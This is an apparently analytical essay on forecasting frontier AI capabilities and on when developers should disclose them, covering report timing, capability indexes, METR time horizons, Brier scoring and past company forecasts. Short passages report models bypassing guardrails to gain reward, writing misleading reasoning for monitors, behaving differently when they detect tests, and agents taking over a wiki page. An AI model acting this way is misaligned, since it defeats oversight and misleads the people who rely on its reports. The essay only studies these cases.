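Suppose a developer starts training a model on January 4, 2027. On March 15, a test shows that an unfinished version can find flaws in software but cannot yet exploit them. Staff start using the finished model on May 3, and the developer releases it to the public on August 2. The table shows when a report would be due under each rule and what a software maintainer could learn from it, assuming the developer complies and the maintainer can see the report.

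| Rule | Report due | What the developer could report | Compared with start of internal use | Warning before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | January 4 | It expects a large gain in hacking ability | 17 weeks before | 30 weeks |
| Early sign | March 15 | An unfinished version finds flaws but cannot exploit them | 7 weeks before | 20 weeks |
| Internal use, with 14 days to report | May 17 | The model builds working attacks in most tests | 2 weeks after | 11 weeks |
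| Fixed dates, at the end of each quarter | June 30 | The same, with two months of incidents | About 8 weeks after | About 5 weeks |
| Public release | August 2 | Full results, including those of outside testers | 13 weeks after | None |

The maintainer could use the January notice to budget for extra staff, but would be unlikely to reorganize a year's work because of one company's expectation. The May report is the first to show that the finished model can attack real software, and it leaves eleven weeks for repairs. An early, vague notice followed by a report soon after internal use begins would therefore help the maintainer more than a report on any single date in the table. Under the proposal by Pistillo and Stix, though, the March report would go to a safety institute, which would have to decide whether to pass it on.

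The five weeks that the quarterly report provides are partly due to luck. If staff had received the model on April 1, the report would still have come on June 30, almost 13 weeks later. If the company had released the model in mid-June, the report would have come after the release. With the original dates, a further delay of three months would move the report to September 30, eight weeks after the public could try the model. Delayed reports are therefore of little use for a model on the normal path to release, but they are useful for models like Model 2, which stay inside the company.

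### Release before use

Even when a report appears promptly, readers depend on the developer's description of the model. Patel would instead give the public the model itself, by amending Amodei's proposal for a waiting period so that no developer could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. Eight days before Patel's proposal, Brinton had argued in *If it's not safe for the public* that developers should be allowed to use only publicly released models for their internal research. In the invented timeline, Patel's rule would keep the developer from using its model for AI research until October 31 instead of May 3, unless it released the model sooner.

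Both arguments start from the view that a model is most dangerous when it helps build the next one, so it should first be proven in ordinary use. Patel expects public access to help developers find and fix alignment problems, alert governments and the public, and make it harder for the leading company to gain extreme power. On this view, companies will not keep the gap between their private and public models small by themselves, because each new model may soon threaten another group of white-collar jobs. Releasing it could provoke the public and the government, while using it privately would not.

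Brinton adds that the delay between internal use and release needlessly intensifies the race between developers, and estimates that the resulting gap averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index between February and September 2026. The rule would not slow AI development enough on its own, but Brinton thinks it is clear, lets companies keep their revenue and allows the United States to stay ahead of China.

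One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release, as many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already believe. Mills's sources describe models that bypass guardrails to earn higher rewards and that write misleading accounts of their reasoning for the people who monitor them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. Some insiders want their companies to stop training new models.

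Patel replies that such models are even less fit to build their successors, just as someone who considers a dog too dangerous for the park should not leave it at home with a baby. This answers the employees' worries about deception, but it does not show that the company should release the model, because the company could neither release it nor use it to build a successor. A footnote in *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that a model too risky for any use might be too dangerous even to train.

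The reply is weaker when the concern is misuse. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because defenders also get less practice, and a sudden jump in what the public can use may catch them unprepared. The note tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it. That seems doubtful, given that nearly all of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed in April.

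Patel would give developers time to build filters and monitors before release, and would let the public version differ from the internal one. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if its model Fable was also available to the public. These allowances make the rule more practical but easier to evade. A company could release a much weaker version, or set a price that almost nobody would pay, and continue its research. To stop this, a regulator would have to decide how similar the two versions must be and then test both.

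A release also helps competitors, who can use the model for their own research or train their models on its output. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of public release, and mentions safeguards that block using a model for frontier AI research. Patel also thinks it might be sensible for public models to refuse such work. But then outsiders could not test the ability that matters most for the speed of AI progress, and would still need the developer to report on it.

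The rule would at least give companies a reason to release models sooner, because holding back a model would also delay their own research. But it would also increase the pressure to rush, because each week spent on filters, tests or a system card before release would delay the company's next model by up to a week.

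## Turning test results into a forecast

To judge next year's models from a developer's latest report, a software maintainer needs a rule for predicting later scores from current ones and some idea of how often that rule has failed.

### Predicting a large model from small ones

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described how it had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. The simplest thing to predict was the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI trained a series of small models in the same way as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and fitted this curve to their results:

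L(C) = a·C^b + c

Here L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. The constants a, b and c are fitted to the small models' results. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as computing power grows, while c is the loss that would remain however much computing power the company used. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the final loss came very close to it.

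A loss figure doesn't measure particular skills, so OpenAI also predicted how many short programming exercises GPT-4 would solve. It left out the 15 hardest exercises, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls with computing power according to a power law. For example, if a small model solves 20% of a set of equally hard exercises and this quantity halves with each tenfold increase in computing power, models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power would solve about 45%, 67% and 82%.

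The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest exercises. OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed. The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Models had been getting worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well.

OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before training large models, and hoped that others would do the same. It does not appear to have published any for a later model. In November 2026 it published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, but these were results rather than predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecaster who extended the old trend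 by nine months would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, while the new trend gives almost 0.12. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, so part of the change could come from training on more code of that kind.

A developer that disclosed only the expected loss of its next model would leave out much of what makes recent models useful, even if the forecast were perfect. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own curve. He explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his figures, lists nearly the same loss for GPT-4o and o3, about 0.904 and 0.902, but they scored 127 and 149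 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137, below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Outsiders making such predictions often have to guess how much computing power a model used. For Claude Mythos Preview, researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed about 10^27 operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December that people tend to overestimate these figures and that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10^26 operations. Mythos Preview may be an exception, but a forecaster whose guess is ten times too high will credit computing power with gains that came from better methods.

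Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict than loss. Forecasts extrapolated from small open models to larger ones tend to be within a couple of percentage points on some benchmarks and much further off on others, partly because some scores fluctuate between neighboring snapshots of the same model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on past data. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from computing power or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then used it to estimate the benchmark score.

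Pimpale and colleagues used a method of the second type to predict that the best AI agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by the start of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved about 81% by then. That is a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead, but the score is a limited measure of whether the repairs are usable. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' repairs that pass the benchmark's tests.

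### Many benchmarks in one score

A general measure of ability needs a way to combine benchmarks of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows one from exam scoring, called item response theory. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built in the same way:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, and b is the question's difficulty. The slope a sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty, and e is the base of natural logarithms. A general index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of results, without needing a result for every model on every benchmark. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5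 scores 150.

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 per index point, a model at 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 73%, and one at 170 would score 88%. Someone who expects the best model to gain 10 points in a year can therefore predict its score on each benchmark in the index. The prediction will be worse for a benchmark that measures an unusual skill, because one number for ability cannot describe a model that is excellent at code and mediocre at everything else.

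To forecast the index itself, Epoch fitted eight curves to past scores, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test. Two straight lines did best overall, one for models that reason at length before answering and another for models that do not. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the data are not enough to determine how fast progress will be.

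The result depends somewhat on where one places the break. Epoch AI puts progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, and 6 points a year for other models. When Epoch AI instead split the full record by date, it found progress of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Both versions give nearly the same forecast for the next year. But a forecaster who had fitted a line in early 2024 would have underestimated the first year's progress by about 7 points.

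### Two readings of Mythos Preview

Anthropic has its own version of the index, called AECI. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few of its benchmarks overlap with Epoch's, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

The choice of index changed how unusual Claude Mythos Preview looked. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article in a forecasting newsletter, reads Anthropic's chart as showing about 153 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and about 161 for Mythos Preview in April. At the earlier pace, a gain of 8 points would have taken about six months. Epoch had not yet scored the model, but an outside estimate of its ECI put it on the existing trend, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

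Todd's best guess is that AECI has more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics drives progress on ECI. That probably explains some of the difference, but a reader replied that the outside estimate was only Anthropic's AECI data converted to Epoch's scale. If so, nobody had tested Mythos Preview on a different set of benchmarks, and the charts differed mainly in which models they compared it with. It was far above the line for earlier Claude models, but about where the industry's line would have been on a chart that included OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic had been behind.

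The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar argument about Anthropic's later progress in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, on ordinary ECI as well as AECI. Each company sped up once, so the two doublings do not amount to a fourfold speedup for the industry. On this view, Anthropic may have sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late, in which case a new straight line is a reasonable forecast. If AI research assistance caused the speedup, the line should keep getting steeper. There are only a few scores a year, which is not yet enough to tell these explanations apart.

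A maintainer would do best to use the industry's trend to predict what attackers will have, since attackers can use any company's model. The AECI trend is better for predicting Anthropic's next model, particularly on coding tasks.

### The internal-public gap in months

Brinton estimated the internal-public gap at about 5 points using a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which dates each internal version from when most of Anthropic's employees could use it. Brinton averaged the daily difference between the best internal model and the best public model. Including the period when Anthropic had withdrawn its model Fable raises the average to 5.4.

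To convert points into time, divide the gap by the number of points that models gain in a year, then multiply by 12:

months = 12 × gap / annual gain

Anthropic put the earlier AECI trend at 13.6 points a year, based on eight models up to Opus 4.6. At that rate, a 5-point gap is about 4.4 months. AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to 新智元's account of METR's assessment in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). At that faster rate, about 25.8 points a year, the same gap is about 2.3 months.

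Using the faster rate shortens the gap in months but doesn't make the public model better. In September, the model available to customers was still 5 points behind the one Anthropic's staff had. The gap in months is only an estimate of how long public models would take to match the staff's model if they kept improving at that rate.

The calculation works only if the gap and the trend use the same AECI scale, and they may not. Todd had heard in the spring that Anthropic had given the score of 130 to the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called 3.6, whereas Epoch gives it to the first. In the figures that Kaplan published in December, the first version has 130 and the second has 133. If GPT-5 stayed at 150 throughout, the distance between 3.6 and GPT-5 was 20 points on Anthropic's original scale and is 17 on the new one. A trend of 13.6 points a year on the old scale would then be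 11.6 on the new one, and the gap would grow to 5.2 months at the earlier rate or 2.7 months at the faster one.

Anthropic may have corrected the scale before it published the 13.6 figure. Nine days earlier, its system card for Mythos Preview had given 15.7 points a year for the trend up to Opus 4.6. Correcting the scale would have reduced that to about 13.3, which is close to 13.6. The estimates of 4.4 and 2.3 months are therefore more likely to be right, but Anthropic could remove the doubt by publishing the old and new scores of the same models. A smaller problem is that the earlier trend includes a few months after October 2025, so it may contain some of the later speed-up.

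By the time of METR's assessment, Anthropic had an internal model called Model 4 that scored 178.6, according to 新智元, while its best public model, Opus 5.5, scored 174.5. A reader can forecast from this gap that Anthropic's public models should reach Model 4's level about two months after Opus 5.5 at the faster rate, or almost four months after it at the earlier rate. This assumes that Anthropic will release a model that good, which it may not do. In December Kaplan's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reported that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

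A model can also be slightly ahead on the index but far ahead in a particular skill. Model 2, an internal model Anthropic described in August, scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, converts this gap to about a month of progress but thinks that estimate is too low, because Anthropic probably did not give an internal model all the general skills of a product. Mowshowitz saw a big improvement over Mythos Preview on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Anyone worried about the automation of AI research would want that result as well as the index score.

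### Time horizons

Index points have no everyday meaning, which is one reason that many forecasters prefer METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each of them six times. It then fits a curve of this kind to the results:

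p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The exponent β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR measures task length by how long the work takes people who are skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. On tasks that take them between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours or do everything a professional does in that time.

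Horizons have grown exponentially, so forecasters describe the trend by its doubling time:

H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

H(m) is the horizon after m months, H₀ is the horizon at the start, and d is the number of months the horizon takes to double. Small differences in d soon lead to large differences in the horizon. In six months, a 12-hour horizon grows to 48 hours if it doubles every three months, 96 hours if it doubles every two, and 768 hours if it doubles every month.

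Even the starting point was uncertain in early 2026. METR first estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then the best public model on this measure, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. On March 3 it corrected a mistake in its method that had affected its estimates, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses about 12 hours. The horizon is also much shorter when the work must be reliable, and Todd gives 14 hours at a 50% success rate but only about one hour at 80%.

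Forecasters had to infer the time horizon of the best internal model at that time from AECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Anthropic's highest estimate of the speed-up, which implies that the two months before Mythos Preview contained about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. If the time horizon doubles every three months, that is 2.86 doublings, which raises it from 12 hours to 87. Todd also relied on Anthropic's data, but used the past correlation between AECI and time horizons and got about 40 hours, less than half as long.

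METR could not say which was closer. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it cannot confidently express the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in hours. METR had also tested the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March. But the summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives its conclusions as a judgment about what the models could do if they went out of control. METR normally publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public.

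### AI-led research as an early sign

A trend in test scores shows a change in the pace of progress only after it has happened. If automating AI research is going to speed up progress, the share of research that AI does should rise before the scores do, so it would be a leading indicator. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

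This is among the most useful numbers a developer has disclosed, because outsiders cannot estimate it from public models. It is also hard to extrapolate, because two measurements fit both a straight line and an S-shaped curve. If the share continues to grow by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach about half in February 2027. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve, on which the odds multiply by the same factor in each period, it will be above 90% by then.

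One reason to doubt the higher forecast is that AI probably took over the easier work first. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remained much weaker at choosing goals. Senior researchers spend much of their time deciding which problems are worth working on. AI might take over most of the other tasks without being able to do this one, in which case its share of the work would rise quickly and then stall.

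The 26% also depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A newer model might rate the same work differently or overrate its own contribution, so Anthropic should keep the same rater over time or have people grade a sample. Human ratings are not very reliable either. The estimate that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's technical staff four times as productive came from an informal poll on the company's internal chat, which 130 people chose to answer.

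Converting the share of research into a speed of AI progress adds more uncertainty. Greenblatt thinks that staff were only about 1.6 times as productive, which Todd calculates would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold productivity gain would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, while Anthropic thinks that even doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one its staff reported. A forecaster who accepts all the productivity figures can still be unsure whether next year will bring 14 points of progress or 25.

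Kaplan's reply to OpenAI proposes tracking AI's effect on the speed of research alongside general capability and the ability to evade monitoring, according to oaoage. Publishing these measures every quarter would make the share of AI-led research much more useful, because with four or five estimates, outsiders could check whether changes in that share come before changes in the index.

### What breaks a forecast

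A test stops being informative when models get nearly everything right. In the invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 180 would score 95% and one at 190 would score 98%. If the answer key has a few errors, nobody can tell these models apart, even though months of progress may separate them. METR's 16-hour limit is the same problem, and harder tasks are expensive to make because skilled people must be paid to spend days on each one. Forecasts should therefore treat a score close to a test's limit as a minimum.

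Developers also train their models on the skills that popular tests measure. Epoch found that progress had accelerated on ECI, time horizons and its mathematics index, all of which depend heavily on programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can easily check the answers. Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts at an unusual machine-learning problem and no outside tools. The record for that test is short, so Epoch could have missed a change in speed. Even so, progress in law or medicine may not follow the trend for code.

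AECI has another weakness here, because most of its benchmarks are Anthropic's own. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the company may optimize more for these tests than for public ones, which would inflate its scores. This could happen without intent to mislead, since researchers naturally work on weaknesses their own tests reveal. A developer could reduce the problem by keeping some tests away from the teams that train its models and reporting those scores separately.

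Forecasts also fail when the measurement method changes. METR has moved to a larger set of tasks since it introduced the time horizon, and its correction in March changed results that forecasters had already used. If a developer starts giving models more time, better tools or more attempts, scores will rise even if the models stay the same. Whoever makes such a change should test a few older models under the new method, so readers can separate the effect of the method from real progress.

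METR's *Notes* reports that recent models can increasingly tell alignment tests from capability tests. Some scores may therefore reflect how a model acts when it suspects it is being tested, which would make them poor predictors of its ordinary behavior.

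## Publishing forecasts and scoring them

Nobody can yet say whether Todd's forecast of 40 hours or the forecast of 87 hours in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* came closer to the time horizon of Anthropic's best internal model. Readers without technical knowledge can judge such forecasters only by their records on forecasts that somebody can check.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast names a test, the testing conditions, the score that counts as success, a deadline and a probability. Google's warning about Gemini's hacking ability had a threshold and a rough date but no probability, so it was equally compatible with Gemini reaching the threshold or missing it. Testing conditions matter because a model that fails with one attempt per task may pass with ten. If the forecast doesn't specify the number of attempts, the forecaster can choose afterwards which result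 to count.

The entry below shows what a developer might file in a public register. It uses the invented developer from the earlier timeline.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filed | January 4, 2027, by the company's chief scientist |
| Test | 50 kinds of browser crash, five trials each; the model must turn the crash into a working attack |
| Threshold | Success in at least 125 of the 250 trials |
| Conditions | Browser sandbox on; eight hours and $500 of computing per trial; no human help; a version of the model that does not refuse |
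| Deadline | June 30, 2027, for any model the company has trained, including internal ones |
| Probability | 60% |
| Who decides | A named outside tester, who publishes the result by July 31 |
| Void if | The company stops the training run for more than 30 days |
| Basis | Scores of the last two models on the same test |
| Revisions | March 15: 75%, after an unfinished version found flaws in software |

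The register keeps the original 60% next to the revised figure, so the company cannot claim in July that it had always forecast 75%. The clause on pauses is included because a developer partly controls the outcome. If it stops training for safety reasons, a low score doesn't measure how well it judged the technology.

*The Wire* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, is a simpler register that already exists. It links news items, each with an archived source, to numbered claims about AI, and keeps them separate from its graded verdicts. Some of the links show how hard it is to settle a loosely worded claim. For example, the evidence filed under the claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 includes a report that DoorDash had received only several hundred orders from outside agents. The site also files a November 2026 headline, that Anthropic was "very close" to AI that can build better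 AI, under three claims. The headline gives no date by which this would happen and no test for it, so it can't be graded as a forecast.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score:

B = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

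Suppose a confident forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and a cautious one gives each of them 60%. If nine of the events happen, the confident forecaster scores (9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.09, and the cautious one scores (9 × 0.16 + 1 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.18. If only six happen, the confident forecaster scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every event a 50% chance, and the cautious one scores 0.24. They would tie if exactly three quarters of the events happened.

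Forecasters minimize their expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event's true chance is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from the randomness of the outcome, so no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero only when p equals q. For an event with a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 90% gives 0.25.

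Some forecasting sites now convert the Brier score into a percentage. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes one scale, the Brier Index, on which coin-flip guessing scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. The conversion doesn't change the rankings.

Forecasts about AI are hard to score fairly because they tend to come true or fail together. One good new training method could push models past ten thresholds in the same month, and anyone who had confidently predicted all ten would look highly skilled. A developer also tests unfinished models, so it can file forecasts about results it has almost seen. A register should therefore have an outside panel answer the same questions on the same day, and judge the developer by how much it beats the panel.

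Such a panel no longer has to be expensive. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. It is still unclear how well they do on conditional questions, such as how likely an attack becomes if a model passes some test.

### Should companies publish their own projections?

A developer's forecast can draw on results that nobody else has seen. Transformer calls on companies to publish projections of risk for the coming months and years alongside their plans for limiting it. Outsiders could then see if a safeguard will take a year to build when the danger it is meant for is expected in six months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that people need to understand where frontier AI is likely to go if they are to have a say in it. It also calls for a legal requirement that developers publicly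 track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such tracking would show how far companies have come but would not have to include a forecast.

A company might publish a forecast it doesn't believe. Investors like to hear that a breakthrough is near, which gives it a reason to forecast an early date. If expecting a dangerous capability would bring new duties, it has a reason to forecast a later one. Lobbying can also favor early dates. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House in a submission that powerful AI would soon emerge, and asked for an extra 50 gigawatts of power capacity by 2027 and tighter export controls on chips. Anthropic may well have believed its date, but a later one would have weakened both requests.

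Scoring gives only weak protection against companies exaggerating their forecasts. If a company believes an event has a 60% chance and publishes 80%, its expected Brier score gets worse by just 0.04, a small penalty if the forecast helps it raise billions of dollars. The bias would show up over many such forecasts, because about 60% of the events would happen instead of 80%. But with 30 independent questions, chance alone typically moves that share by about nine percentage points, so it would take at least 30 to show the bias convincingly. A developer that publishes three forecasts a year could therefore exaggerate them for a decade before there was enough evidence to show it.

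Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework." He was talking about safety testing, but companies have also graded their own forecasts.

### Two company forecasts come due

On March 6, 2025, Anthropic (2025) submitted advice to the White House on its AI Action Plan. In announcing the submission, the company said it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It said these systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason through tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks while asking for clarification when necessary, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

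As of early December 2026, the forecast has a few months left to run. AI has shown the first property in mathematics, where it has solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But the forecast covers "most disciplines", including biology and engineering, and Anthropic gave no test for any of them. The third property is closer, but agents still need a good deal of help with long tasks. The fourth could mean anything from operating one laboratory robot to running a whole laboratory. Anthropic also did not say whether a model counts if only its own staff can use it, and this could decide whether the forecast came true, because the internal models are much stronger. Two fair-minded judges could disagree about the result in April. The forecast can't be given a Brier score either, because it had no probability. Still, the date looks much more plausible now than it did to most forecasters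 in 2025.

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

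OpenAI published more evidence than companies usually do. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 worth of agent work a day at public prices. Agents' success rate rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths, as judged by an AI classifier. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output.

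Most of these figures measure how much the agents are used. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total, so the 3.1 figure does not measure how many researchers the agents could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. The success rates are better evidence, but they leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and those tasks are shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition. The need for help does not refute the claim, since an intern needs supervision too.

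OpenAI probably built something that deserves the name "automated research intern", but its definition has no required success rate and no limit on human help, so the goal would have been difficult to miss. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) makes the related complaint that the company set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result. The company also chooses what to disclose. Fortune (2026) reported that evidence emerged that same week of an incident OpenAI had not disclosed, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki page.

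OpenAI's next deadline, for an automated AI researcher, is March 2028. The company still has time to publish a test that specifies a set of research projects, a required success rate and a limit on human interventions, and to ask an outsider to run it.

### The record of outsiders

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

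| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
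| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027 at 7%. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.93², or 0.86. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

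Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also did not realize that on such a trend, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4%, a forecast that adds another two points is therefore much too low.

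The timing of the exercise exaggerates the pattern somewhat. A check in October can show that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but not yet that it was too high. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for frontier companies by the end of the year may turn out to be too high, but it can't be counted as a miss until January. The gaps in mathematics and programming are too wide for timing to explain, and some of those scores had passed the forecasts a full year early. Most outsiders did correctly expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

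*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and experts who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025.

### Virology scores and laboratory work

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that tournament, published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* in July 2025. For the study, it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised it for 13 scenarios about what AI models could do. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% in the scenario where models matched the best of five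 teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

Most participants also predicted that models would not match a top team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025. The median expert was therefore still putting the risk at 0.3% when their own conditional forecast implied 1.5%. Asking for that conditional forecast in advance revealed the discrepancy. The forecasts also suggested what might help. In another scenario, where half of non-experts could make influenza, safeguards in the models and screening of DNA orders lowered the predicted risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

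In a later experiment, forecasters instead overestimated how well novices with AI would do. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use the AI models available in summer 2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete all three tasks, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI. Superforecasters predicted 16% for the AI group, and virologists predicted 40%.

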